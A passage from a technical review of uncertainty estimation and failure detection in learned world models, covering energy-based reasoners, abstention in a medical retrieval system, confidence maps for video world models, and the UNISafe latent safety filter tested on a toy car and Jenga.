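Sudoku is a cleaner test because every puzzle has one correct solution and nothing is hidden or random. In *Energy-Based Reasoners*, Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) apply gradient descent to a latent state that the model decodes into a solution. On 422,786 test puzzles, correct runs reached lower energies than incorrect ones. Choosing the lowest-energy result of five runs raised accuracy from 99.4% to 99.9%. Choosing the run that had settled most completely worked less well. Stopping each run once its gradient was small kept accuracy at 99.9% and cut computation by a factor of 10.8.

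The stopping rule works partly because Chen and colleagues trained for it. Earlier models of this type sometimes settled on wrong answers, so Chen and colleagues added a loss that trains the latent state to settle when the solution is correct and to keep moving when it is wrong. Without that loss, single-run accuracy fell from 99.0% to 45.3%. EBT-Policy's published training procedure has no equivalent term. In a maze task, the first form of the energy was lower for long detours than for short paths, because each cell on the path reduced the total, so they had to force every cell's contribution to be positive.

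For robots, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EqC*, test a signal that does not depend on the energy's level. Their policy climbs the energy, so high values mark good actions. Training fixes the slope along a straight line from random noise to the demonstrated action, which determines how much energy the policy should still gain from each point on that line. The warning signal is the average departure from this expectation over the K steps:

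U = (1/K) Σₖ | (E(x̂) − E(xₖ)) / ‖x̂ − x₀‖² − C(τₖ) |.

Here x₀ is the initial noise, xₖ the actions after k steps and x̂ the final actions. τₖ is the fraction of the path covered, and C(τₖ) is the remaining gain expected from training. A constant added to the energy cancels in the difference. If U stays above a threshold for several replanning steps in a row, an expert takes over.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues tested the signal, U, on simulated household tasks, with and without changes to the camera, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the sensor noise or the layout. U separated failed from successful runs with an AUROC of 0.924. Diff-DAgger, a detector based on a generative policy's training loss, reached 0.889 on the same policy as U and 0.843 on a standard policy. At the chosen threshold, U flagged 77.9% of failures and 8.5% of successes.

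This is much stronger evidence than a single retry, but it is hard to interpret because the conditions were pooled. The policy succeeded in 94% of the original tasks but only 39% of those with a changed starting pose. A score that only detected the changed pose would catch many failures without separating successful runs from failed ones within that condition. The threshold came from a random tenth of the same pool, so it was already fitted to every type of change.

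Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a learned energy to cut short a world model's imagined rollouts. The energy scores a state, an action and a possible next state, and the model searches for next states with low energy. If the lowest energy it finds is above a threshold, the rollout ends. Training contrasts the observed next state with nearby false ones, made by adding noise to its encoding and then descending the energy. Fang and colleagues report more accurate predictions over several steps and higher rewards on standard simulated control tasks. Neither result measures how often the threshold stops a wrong prediction or lets a correct one through.

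As in an EBT, the loss does not determine how energy levels compare across situations, because it compares next states only for the same state and action. The false next states used in training also lie close to real ones, so there is little reason to expect high energy in a new room or with a new object.

### Abstaining from medical questions

*Energy Landscapes Enable Reliable Abstention in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Shankar, Wong and colleagues, 2025) studies a system that retrieves passages from clinical guidelines and has a language model answer from them. The system allows a direct test of energy-based abstention, although it is not a world model. It should refuse questions about finance, for example, and also questions about prostate disease if its guidelines cover only obstetrics and gynaecology. Medical questions outside the guidelines are more dangerous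 because the language model may produce a convincing answer that has no support in them.

ChatGPT generated 2.6 million questions from the guidelines, and clinicians checked a subset. Shankar and colleagues selected 100,000 representative questions as anchors for training. An existing text encoder turns each question into 1,024 numbers, and a small network reduces these to 256 and then to a single energy value. The system passes low-energy questions to the language model and abstains or makes a referral when the energy is high.

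Each anchor has a positive example, which is the question most similar to it in the corpus, and several negative examples. The loss has a similarity term, which places the anchor closer to the positive than to the negatives, and an energy term:

L = λ · softplus(E_P − E_N + m).

E_P is the positive's energy, E_N the negative's, m a margin and λ a weight. The softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ) in its simplest form, is close to zero for very negative x and close to x for large x. With m and λ equal to 1, the loss is 0.13 when the negative's energy is 3 higher than the positive's and 1.31 when the two energies are equal. Further terms apply the same kind of penalty to the most difficult negatives.

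For the hard negatives, a language model rewrote each anchor for another specialty, for instance replacing "uterus" with "prostate", while keeping the form of the question. The easy negatives come from a general medical examination dataset and from SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions. Ordinary questions from the guideline corpus also serve as negatives. They are reasonable negatives for the similarity term, but the energy term raises their energy even though the system should answer them.

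Shankar and colleagues compare the energy with two baselines. The softmax baseline classifies questions as inside or outside the domain and is trained on the same kinds of examples as the energy model. The nearest-neighbour baseline measures a question's similarity to its five closest neighbours in the corpus and needs no negative examples. All three methods use thresholds set on separate validation questions.

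When training included every kind of negative, the energy had an AUROC of 0.961 on hard questions, compared with 0.950 for softmax and 0.855 for nearest neighbours. The FPR95 was 23.5% for the energy and 33.1% for softmax. If familiar questions count as positives, as in the work of Liu and colleagues, a system using the energy would still answer nearly a quarter of the hard questions at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. On easy questions, all three methods had AUROCs above 0.98, and nearest neighbours did best.

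The advantage over softmax is real but small, which is unsurprising because both methods train a small network on the same encodings to separate labelled in-distribution examples from labelled out-of-distribution ones. The softmax classifier here is also a stronger baseline than the softmax confidence of an ordinary image classifier, which is trained without out-of-distribution examples.

### How much depends on the negatives

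The paper's ablations contradict the abstract's claim that the choice of negatives is "not essential for generalisation to hard cases". The table gives AUROCs for energy models trained without one kind of negative, with nearest neighbours for comparison.

| Score | Negatives in training | Hard questions | Easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | All kinds | 0.961 | above 0.98 |
| Energy | No hard ones | about 0.58 | 0.997 |
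| Energy | No easy ones | at least 0.95 | 0.633 |
| Nearest neighbours | None | 0.855 | 0.998 |

When trained without hard negatives, the energy was only slightly better than guessing on hard questions. When trained without easy negatives, it accepted almost all questions that had little to do with women's health at the FPR95 threshold. The softmax baseline failed in the same way, scoring 0.663 on easy questions. Whichever kind of negative was left out, the nearest-neighbour score did far better on that kind of question, although it had learned from no negatives.

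Nearest neighbours ranked well on hard questions, with an AUROC of 0.855, but the average of its two error rates at the fixed threshold was above 42%, close to the 50% of random guessing. A threshold suited to the hard questions would have done much better, so part of this failure comes from poor calibration.

An energy function trained on negatives seems to learn the boundary between the guideline questions and the specific out-of-scope questions it was shown. The loss does not require high energy elsewhere. Liu and colleagues' image classifier also improved when trained on outliers, but those came from a broad collection of web images. Substituting one medical specialty for another covers only a narrow part of what patients might ask. Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic questions may miss the complexity of real ones and that no clinician has used the system in practice.

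### Two meanings of high energy

In an EBT, high energy after the descent means that the model has not found a prediction or action that fits the context well. The cause may be an ambiguous situation, an unfamiliar input or a descent that stopped too early, and further steps can be expected to help only in the last case. In the medical system, the energy depends only on the question. The model computes it before any answer exists, so more computation cannot lower it, and the system should abstain when it is high. The classifier energy score also depends only on the input, but the medical system's training directly compares the energies of different questions. This makes a single threshold easier to justify than in an EBT.

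Neither energy directly measures whether the final output is correct. A gynaecological question may have low energy even when the guidelines contain no answer, because the score does not depend on the retrieved passages. Shankar and colleagues did not connect their detector to a complete answering system, so the effect of abstention on wrong answers is unknown.

The medical ablations are the most direct evidence of how well the energy works as a detector on kinds of input absent from both training and threshold setting. The results are unfavourable, with AUROCs of about 0.58 and 0.63, which a different threshold would not raise. Gladstone and colleagues report favourable results on unfamiliar text and noisier images, but they measured the quality of the predictions, not how well the energy works as a warning. To test the warning in a robot, one could set EqC's threshold using six of the seven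 types of change, then count missed failures and false alarms on the seventh.

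## Video models that mark the parts of a prediction to distrust

Most of the scores so far give one number for a whole prediction, but a generated video can be right across the background and wrong only where a gripper touches a cup. It may still look convincing. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) argues that standard training rewards convincing video without controlling the errors that mislead a planner. Alrasheed and colleagues' detector, MEND, finds wrong patches by how implausible they are. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) took a more direct approach in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*. Their method, C³, trains a network on the video model's own mistakes.

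### A probability for each latent value

The world model in C³ is a diffusion transformer. It takes the first frame of a video and the robot's planned actions, starts from random noise, and removes the noise in steps until it has latent states for the later frames. A decoder turns these states into images. Each image patch corresponds to several latent numbers, and C³ gives each number its own confidence.

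The confidence comes from a probe, a smaller transformer that takes the video model's internal features, the actions and the current noise level as input. It outputs q, the estimated probability that a latent value lies within a distance ε of the true one. The training label y, which comes from comparing predictions with recorded videos, is 1 if the error is at most ε and 0 otherwise. The probe's gradients don't reach the video model, so training the probe doesn't change the generated video. Unlike the predicted variances in VJEPA, this approach doesn't assume Gaussian errors.

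Mei and colleagues built three versions. One uses a fixed error threshold ε, and another sorts errors into bins. The most flexible takes ε as an extra input, so the same trained model can estimate how likely an error is to stay below 0.2 or 0.6.

### Why the true probability scores best

The fixed version trains on the Brier score, (q − y)². Like the energy score for forecasts, it is a proper scoring rule. Suppose that in situations of a certain kind the video model places the gripper within ε of its true position 70% of the time. The expected loss of a probe that outputs q is

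0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21.

The squared term is never negative, so the loss is lowest at q = 0.7, where it equals 0.21. The loss is 0.25 at q = 0.5 and 0.30 at q = 1, which claims certainty. The expected absolute error |q − y| is 0.7 − 0.4q, which keeps falling until q = 1, so training on it would push every confidence above one half to certainty. The other versions of C³ can use cross-entropy, which is also proper. Swapping one rule for the other changed the calibration error by only about 0.0003.

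The remaining 0.21 is there because the probe's inputs cannot distinguish the cases in which the gripper ends up in the right place from the others. With features that separated them, the loss could fall to zero. A proper scoring rule therefore rewards both calibration and the ability to tell good predictions from bad ones, but only on data like the training data. Mei and colleagues' proof of calibration assumes that the probe reaches the optimum of its training loss, and the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) notes that such methods guarantee calibration only within the training distribution.

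### From probabilities to a coloured map

To make the probabilities visible, Mei and colleagues encode plain red, green and blue frames into latent space. They blend the three according to the confidence at each position and decode the result like any other frame. Blue marks regions that are probably accurate, green marks regions that are probably inaccurate, and red marks those in between. A region with a confidence of 0.02, which is almost certainly wrong, appears green, so an operator who looked only for red would miss it. A looser tolerance ε turns more of the picture blue.

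In the published examples, the background is mostly blue. Red appears around the moving gripper, around soft objects as it grasps them, inside a cabinet as its door opens, and on an object the video model invented.

### Calibration on robot recordings

Two numbers summarise the calibration. Both are calculated by grouping predictions by confidence and finding the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of predictions that were accurate. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size, and the maximum calibration error is the largest gap.

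Mei and colleagues trained C³ on Bridge, a set of recordings of a WidowX arm in 24 environments, and tested it on 110 held-out trajectories. All three versions were close to perfectly calibrated, though the adjustable one was somewhat underconfident when ε was small. On 83 trajectories from DROID, which has a different arm, several cameras and more varied scenes, the expected calibration error was 0.073 and the maximum was 0.174. Calibration also depends on how the model generates the video. The expected calibration error rose to about 0.33 with diffusion forcing, which gives each frame its own noise level.

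Most patches have small errors, so a probe could reach a low calibration error by giving all of them the same high confidence. The correlation between confidence and error is a better test of whether the probe can find the inaccurate patches. It was −0.37 for the fixed version on Bridge, −0.17 for the adjustable one, and −0.15 on DROID. These correlations have the expected sign but are weak. In a separate comparison, the spread among several videos generated from the same input correlated with the error at 0.42, slightly stronger than the probe's −0.36, but measuring the spread takes several times as much computation.

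*ConfAL-WM* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attached a similar probe to another video world model. The rank correlation between predicted risk and actual error was 0.54 for patches. The probe detected the worst 5% of patches with an AUROC of 0.761, but only roughly 23% of the patches it ranked in the riskiest 5% were actually among the worst 5% (an intersection over union of 0.13). Such a map therefore shows only the general area of a problem. Liu, Wu and colleagues used the scores to choose training data, giving riskier tasks a larger share of a fixed budget. The resulting model beat one trained on randomly chosen data on all nine of their measures.

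### Unfamiliar scenes with a real robot

For out-of-distribution tests, Mei and colleagues recorded 50 trajectories with a real WidowX arm in a toy kitchen, ten for each of five changes:

- unfamiliar objects in the background, such as a skeleton
- coloured lighting
- more clutter
- new target objects, or known ones in new positions
- a towel or soft toy attached to the gripper

They then had the model generate a video from the same actions and compared it with the recording. Under extreme lighting, the model recoloured the scene to resemble its training data, and the map marked the recoloured regions as uncertain.

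The paper reports only a very small loss of calibration in these scenes. It gives an expected error of 0.0998 and a maximum of 0.171 but attributes them to an earlier section, so it is unclear whether they describe the unfamiliar scenes or the ordinary ones. The result is still encouraging because the probe had not trained on any of these changes, but it comes from one kitchen, and patches of the same video are far from independent. The paper calls this out-of-distribution detection but gives no AUROC or false-alarm rate for separating unfamiliar scenes from familiar ones.

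### Assigning errors to parts of the model

A map shows where a prediction may be wrong but not which part of the model caused the error. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, address that question in simulation. They trained a model with 350 million parameters, based on Dreamer 4, on 200 control tasks ranging from robot arms to Atari games. They call an output a hallucination if it looks plausible but departs from what the environment does, and they test for three kinds:

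1. **Encoder and decoder.** Encode a real frame and decode it immediately, without predicting anything. Any error in the result comes from this pair. In an unfamiliar maze, the agent and the goal came back in the right places, but the walls were those of a maze from the training data.
2. **Dynamics that ignore the action.** Shuffle the actions among the examples and measure the prediction error again. If it rises by less than 10%, the model is mostly ignoring the actions.
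3. **Dynamics over several steps.** Compare an imagined rollout with a trivial forecast that repeats the last real frame. If the rollout is no better, it counts as divergent. In Pong, for example, the ball may jump back into play after a point.

The paper sometimes describes the three stages as encoder, dynamics and decoder, but the maze test cannot distinguish encoder errors from decoder errors. The walls may have been missing from the latent state, or the decoder may have drawn the wrong ones.

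These tests require the true frames. To get a warning in advance, Hansen and Wang compute three signals from the prediction itself, without labels or extra training. The round-trip residual, ‖ẑ − Enc(Dec(ẑ))‖, measures how much the predicted latent state ẑ changes when the model decodes it into a picture and encodes that picture again. Flow instability measures how much the estimate of the final result still changes in the later denoising steps. Inter-seed variance is the spread among predictions that start from different random noise. All three rise when a lot is moving, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the average change in the latent state per step.

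### How well the signals predict errors

On 9,000 held-out sequences from the training tasks, the rank correlation between each signal and rollout quality had an absolute value of about 0.80. The table gives AUROCs for two of the three kinds of hallucination.

| Signal | Action ignored | Rollout divergent |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
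| Inter-seed variance | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Flow instability, not divided by motion | 0.752 | 0.854 |

The divergence figures are less impressive than they look, because the amount of motion alone reaches 0.927. The definition of divergence probably explains this. For example, one rollout might have an error of 2 in a nearly still scene, where repeating the last frame gives an error of 1. Another might have an error of 4 in a busy scene, where repeating the last frame gives 10. Only the first counts as divergent, although its error is half as large. Dividing a signal by the amount of motion also raises it in still scenes, so some of its agreement with divergence is built in. The correlation of 0.80 uses the same comparison with a repeated frame. The results for ignored actions are better evidence that the signals add information beyond the amount of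 motion.

These AUROCs also seem to compare tasks with each other. One of Hansen and Wang's baselines, the number of training frames per task, is constant within a task and would otherwise score 0.5. A signal that identifies difficult tasks may not identify when a prediction fails during a run.

Inter-seed variance can also be low when the outcome is uncertain, as Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026) show in *CaliBench*. They had six recent video models generate 32 videos for each of nine scenes with known odds, such as a die roll or a ball falling through rows of pegs. In 28 of the 44 combinations of model and scene they could test, the outcomes differed significantly from the true odds, usually because the model produced too few of the possible outcomes. Google's Veo 3.1 rolled the same number in all 32 videos of the die, so the variance between outcomes was zero and would wrongly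 indicate that the roll of a fair die was certain. Sadeghi and colleagues also point out that nobody has checked C³ against known physical odds.

### Data that reduced hallucination

Hansen and Wang attribute all three kinds of hallucination to gaps in the training data. The 20 tasks with the most frames supply 26% of the training data, and the 20 with the fewest supply only 0.7%. When they continued training with every task sampled equally often, rollout quality on the training tasks rose by 0.88 decibels, equivalent to an 18% lower squared error, and the predictions depended more on the actions. Rollouts on ten unseen tasks did not improve and remained more than 12 decibels worse than repeating the last frame.

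New data helped much more. In one condition, a planner searched for actions whose predicted outcomes had a high round-trip residual, then carried out those actions in the simulator. Hansen and Wang collected 50 trajectories per task this way and compared them with 50 from other sources. The table shows results on the unseen tasks after further training. Scores range from 0 to 1, and acting at random scores 0.118.

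| Additional data | Rollout against repeated frame (dB) | Task score when planning |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.52 | 0.276 |
| Robot does nothing | +0.66 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.66 | 0.228 |
| Actions with high residual | +3.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.84 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.89 | 0.362 |
| All of these | +4.02 | 0.390 |

Choosing actions by the residual led to better planning than choosing them at random, and the results came close to those from expert data. The smaller differences are uncertain because each task had only three test episodes. Random actions improved the video by 15 decibels but lowered the task score, so better video does not guarantee better plans.

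The experiment also supports the division into stages. When Hansen and Wang retrained only the dynamics on the random-action data, rollouts remained 11.29 decibels worse than a repeated frame. Retraining the encoder and decoder as well produced the +2.66 in the table. Most of the error on unseen tasks therefore came from the encoder and decoder. Before retraining, the normalised residual averaged 3.86 on unseen tasks and 1.33 on familiar ones, so it was higher in new environments. It may still miss cases like the maze, because encoding a picture with familiar walls again should change it little.

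### Changed dynamics and the decision to stop

The signals from C³ and from Hansen and Wang can both be computed before the robot acts, since they require only the current observations, the planned actions and the model's computation. Neither study tested a change in dynamics on its own. When Mei and colleagues attached objects to the gripper, they chose light ones to change its appearance "without noticeably altering the robot dynamics". Hansen and Wang's unseen tasks differ from the training tasks in both appearance and rules, so the change in appearance alone could explain the high residual.

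Neither method would detect that the block is heavier. C³ often marks a grasped object as uncertain because one frame does not show its weight or friction, but its uncertainty map would be just as red for a block of ordinary weight. Hansen and Wang's signals would not change with the weight either. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) reports the same problem in ensembles, whose disagreement rises when the lighting changes but not when friction does.

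Neither study used its estimates to make a robot decline to act. Mei and colleagues had already recorded the robot's movements when they generated the videos. Hansen and Wang's planner sought out the actions with the least reliable predictions, which is a sensible way to collect data in a simulator but could be dangerous on a real robot.

A robot that used C³ to abstain would also need a rule for turning thousands of probabilities into one decision. If confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.20 in the 1% of the picture around the gripper, the average over the whole picture drops by less than 0.01. Liu, Wu and colleagues found that averaging worked best for choosing training data, but a safety stop would have to give more weight to the regions that matter for the task.

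Other systems do act on related signals, mostly inside the model. *SC3-Eval* (2026) ends an unreliable generated rollout before it distorts the evaluation of a robot policy, and *HaWMPO* (2026) gives suspect imagined clips less weight in policy learning. *Decoupled Drift-Diffusion World Models for Consistent Future Frame Prediction* (2026) uses an uncertainty map to decide which regions of the next frame to generate by random sampling. *When to Trust Imagination* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes what a real robot does, but its signal arrives later, as the robot moves. The robot compares the imagined future with new camera images and replans when the two no longer match. Over six tasks, average success rose by 9.17% compared with a version that replanned at fixed intervals, with 74% fewer calls to the model.

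## A safety filter for a robot playing Jenga

A safety filter checks each action a robot is about to take and either lets it through or replaces it with a safer one. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a filter called UNISafe, which treats uncertainty about a world model's predictions as a danger to avoid.

### Failure and the point of no return

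UNISafe extends an earlier filter for failures that are easy to see but hard to write as equations, such as sweets spilling from an open bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built that filter from three parts:

1. A failure classifier gives each latent state z a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if the state shows a failure. It learns from images labelled safe or unsafe.
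2. A value function V(z) gives the lowest margin the robot will encounter from z onwards if it acts as safely as possible. A negative value means that the robot can no longer avoid failure.
3. A fallback policy chooses the action that leads to the highest value.

The value function satisfies

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) },

where z′ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action a. This calculation comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, a method in control theory for finding the states from which failure is unavoidable. Engineers traditionally solve it on a grid of positions and speeds, which is not feasible for a latent state with hundreds of numbers. Nakamura and colleagues instead train a network to approximate V by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts.

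Suppose a tower can be upright, tipping or fallen, with margins 1, 1 and −1. A tipping tower falls whatever the robot does, so its value is min(1, −1) = −1 even though nothing has fallen yet. An upright tower stays upright if the robot pulls gently and starts to tip if the robot yanks, so its value is min(1, max(1, −1)) = 1. The filter allows the gentle pull and overrides the yank. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' simulations, the classifier detected a failure at step 28, when two blocks had fallen. The value function was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip.

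Before each action, the filter predicts the next latent state and computes its value. The robot carries out the action if the value is above a small margin δ, and otherwise the fallback policy takes over. In 50 simulated trials, the filter reduced the share of trials with a fallen block from 36% to 20%. Nakamura and colleagues note that any assurance of safety is relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

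### A car that jumps to safety

A toy car shows how gaps in that data can make the filter fail. The car drives at a constant speed and can only turn left, turn right or go straight. It must avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle, but the world model's training data do not show what happens when the car enters the rectangle. When an imagined rollout steers the car into the rectangle, the next predicted picture shows the car in a safe place elsewhere.

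The failure classifier does not flag that picture as a failure, so the value function can stay positive all the way into the rectangle. In the tower example, the equivalent mistake would be predicting that a tipping tower rights itself. The tipping tower's value would then be min(1, 1) = 1, and the filter would allow the yank. The value function also takes the maximum over actions, so it tends to select actions whose outcomes the model predicts too favourably.

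Missing data can also make a filter too cautious. Nakamura and colleagues trained one world model on data from a car that only drove straight or turned left. The resulting filter classified a position as unsafe if avoiding the obstacle required a right turn.

As with the errors that MEND misses, the predicted state itself looks ordinary. The combination of the action and the state before the jump is unusual, so UNISafe computes its uncertainty from those two.

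### Treating uncertainty as failure

UNISafe changes the ordinary filter in five steps:

1. Train an ensemble of small networks, five for the robot arm and ten for the car. Each takes the current latent state and the action, and predicts a Gaussian distribution over the next latent state.
2. Measure their disagreement, u, with the Jensen–Rényi divergence.
3. Use familiar trajectories kept out of training to set a threshold ε for u.
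4. Replace the failure margin with min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}, where κ is a positive weight. The margin is now negative if the state shows a failure or if the disagreement is above the threshold.
5. Learn the value function and the fallback policy again, treating z and u together as the state.

The fifth step lets UNISafe avoid highly uncertain predictions in advance, as well as detect them. If every action from a state leads to such a prediction, that state's value is also negative, and the filter steers the robot away before it gets there. In the tower example, the false prediction that a tipping tower rights itself would have a high u, so the tipping tower would have a negative value again and the filter would block the yank.

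The ensemble is separate from the world model. Seo and colleagues explain that an ensemble of RSSMs would be unstable to train, because the latent states it predicts keep changing as the encoder learns. They also found that the RSSM's predicted variance did not represent randomness reliably, which agrees with Becker and Neumann's results. The separate ensemble needs less computation, but they acknowledge that it may not capture the world model's true uncertainty.

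### The Jensen–Rényi divergence

Like the entropy formula for ensemble disagreement, the divergence subtracts average uncertainty from total uncertainty:

u = H( (1/K) Σₖ fₖ ) − (1/K) Σₖ H(fₖ).

Here fₖ is the Gaussian predicted by member k of K, and H is the Rényi entropy of order 2, which equals −ln ∫ p(z)² dz. The ordinary entropy of a mixture of Gaussians has no exact formula, but this one does, because squaring the mixture gives products of pairs of Gaussians, whose integrals are known exactly. The robot can therefore compute u without drawing samples.

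For two members with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance Δ apart, the formula becomes

u = ln 2 − ln(1 + exp(−Δ²/(4σ²))).

If Δ is 0.2, the divergence is 0.38 for σ = 0.1 but only 0.005 for σ = 1, where the difference between the means is small compared with the noise. The variance of the two means is 0.01 in both cases, so a filter that used this variance could classify ordinary randomness as ignorance.

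The divergence is better for detecting disagreement between members than for measuring how large it is. It cannot exceed ln K, which is 1.61 for five members and 2.30 for ten, and small differences add up across the coordinates of the latent state. With 1,000 coordinates, two members whose means differ by a tenth of a standard deviation in each coordinate already reach a divergence of 0.61, close to their maximum of 0.69.

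### A threshold from whole trajectories

For Jenga, Seo and colleagues set the threshold using 30 trajectories held out of training. They computed u at every step and took each trajectory's 90th percentile. The threshold is the 28th smallest of these 30 values, because 31 × 0.9 rounds up to 28. This is the ranking rule of split conformal prediction, applied to whole trajectories instead of single predictions because successive steps are not independent. Using each trajectory's maximum would reduce false alarms, but a few noisy steps could raise the threshold so much that the filter missed unfamiliar transitions.

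The guarantee applies to a new trajectory from the same source as the 30 calibration trajectories. With a probability of at least 90%, at least 90% of its steps will be below the threshold. A familiar trajectory of 200 steps can therefore contain 20 false alarms and still meet the condition. Up to one trajectory in ten can contain any number, so at worst 19% of familiar steps would trigger an alarm. This 90% probability is an average over possible calibration sets. With only 30 trajectories, there is about a 4% chance of drawing a set for which fewer than 80% of new trajectories meet the condition.

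The guarantee puts no limit on missed detections. If all the ensemble members always made the same prediction, u would be zero at every step, even in unfamiliar situations, so the filter would satisfy the guarantee without ever raising an uncertainty alarm.

An alarm can also be false, and the share of alarms that are false depends partly on how common unfamiliar steps are. Seo and colleagues argue that steps above the threshold "can be reliably classified as OOD" because familiar steps rarely exceed it. But if 10 steps out of 1,000 are unfamiliar and all of them trigger an alarm, along with 5% of the other 990, about 50 of the 60 alarms are false.

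*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) calibrates a danger score on held-out hazards, which are actions known to lead to an unsafe state. With 99 hazards and a tolerated miss rate of 5%, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. A new hazard from the same source has at most a 5% chance of scoring below this threshold and being missed. The bound does not cover new kinds of hazard because it requires examples of failures for calibration.

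The bound can also make a filter refuse many safe actions. If an encoder gives a safe and a dangerous situation the same latent state, a filter that blocks one must block the other. Mootz and colleagues group similar latent states and actions into cells and count the safe actions that share a cell with a hazard. If 60 of 200 safe actions do, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least 30% of the safe actions to block every recorded hazard. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) notes that these filters rely on a central assumption that the latent state contains the features needed to judge safety.

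### Results with the toy car

To test the filter on failures absent from training, Seo and colleagues used 1,000 training recordings of a car that never entered two forbidden strips at the edges of the scene. They compared several uncertainty scores within the same filter, calibrating each threshold on the same held-out data. The simulator's exact equations determined whether each position and heading was safe. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe states, and the last column shows how often the filter kept the car safe while it was driving.

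| Uncertainty score | Accuracy on safe states | Accuracy on unsafe states | Balanced accuracy | Safe drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Rényi divergence | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Variance of the ensemble's means | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Largest predicted variance | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Density of state and action | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Density of state alone | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.64 |

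A filter based only on the density of latent states missed 44% of the unsafe states, as expected if the model's wrong predictions look like ordinary states. Adding the action raised balanced accuracy from 0.77 to 0.92. The action can help because a predicted position may be common in the training data even when steering towards the forbidden strip from the previous position is rare.

But high balanced accuracy did not ensure safe driving. The density of state and action scored almost as well as the ensemble's variance, but it kept the car safe in only 77% of drives, compared with 94% for the variance. One possible reason is that the fallback policy favours states with high values, so it can steer towards unsafe states that the detector misses.

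The divergence performed only slightly better than plain ensemble variance. Seo and colleagues attribute this to the car's movements, which have little randomness for the divergence to separate out. The choice of threshold mattered much more. Raising it 0.3 above the calibrated value reduced accuracy on unsafe states from 0.95 to 0.43, while lowering it by 0.3 reduced accuracy on safe states from 0.93 to 0.85.

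A second test placed a circular obstacle in the middle of the scene. The training data combined 1,000 expert recordings, which stayed well clear of danger, with a varying number of random recordings, some of which ended in a collision. The table gives the balanced accuracy of the two filters.

| Random recordings | Ordinary filter | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
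| 50 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

UNISafe's advantage disappeared once the data contained enough examples of danger. With 50 random recordings, UNISafe kept the car safe in 82% of tests from 181 difficult starting positions, where the car was heading towards the obstacle, and the ordinary filter did so in 63%. Over about 10,000 starting positions, the two were nearly equal, at 97% and 98%.

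The car could also leave the area covered by the training data and enter states that were unfamiliar but safe. To keep the filter from treating every exit as a failure, Seo and colleagues tracked the car's true position and removed the uncertainty penalty outside that area. A real robot would usually not have this information, so it would have to treat harmless unfamiliar states as dangerous.

### Plucking a block from a stack

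The next task used a simulated robot arm with two cameras. The arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. A Dreamer agent proposed the actions, and the world model trained on 3,000 recordings of the agent's safe and unsafe attempts. The table shows the results from 1,000 random starting positions. Attempts counted as incomplete if they ran out of time without succeeding or failing.

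| Filter | Success | Failure | Incomplete | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Ordinary filter | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 7% |
| UNISafe with the divergence | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 38% |
| UNISafe with ensemble variance | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 51% |
| UNISafe with largest predicted variance | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 39% |
| UNISafe with density | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 28% |

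Counting uncertainty as failure cut the failure rate by a third, from 0.30 with the ordinary filter to 0.20. Ensemble variance had a slightly lower failure rate than the divergence, but over 1,000 trials chance could explain the difference. Its main disadvantage was leaving 28% of attempts incomplete, against 8% for the divergence. That gap supports the argument for removing ordinary randomness from the score, which the toy car experiment had hardly tested.

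How often the arm finished the task also depended on the policy UNISafe filtered. With a Diffusion Policy that imitated safe demonstrations, failures fell from 44% without a filter to 15% with UNISafe, but 28% of attempts were incomplete. The ordinary filter raised this policy's failure rate to 51%.

A harder version of the task varied the size, weight and friction of the blocks. The Dreamer agent failed in 52% of attempts without a filter, 49% with the ordinary filter and 22% with UNISafe. The change in size is visible, so this test does not show whether UNISafe can respond to a change in weight or friction alone.

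### Jenga with a real arm

For the hardware test, a Franka arm had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The training set contained 480 successful attempts, 90 failures and 150 random movements that did not touch the tower. The blocks always started in the same arrangement, apart from small differences in position.

A person first controlled the arm remotely while UNISafe checked each movement. The filter allowed the careful tilting and pulling needed to remove a block and overrode abrupt movements that could have brought down the tower. Seo and colleagues then replayed 50 sequences of actions that had previously made the tower collapse. It fell in 4 of the replays with UNISafe and 41 with the ordinary filter. UNISafe overrode 19% of the actions, compared with 8% for the ordinary filter.

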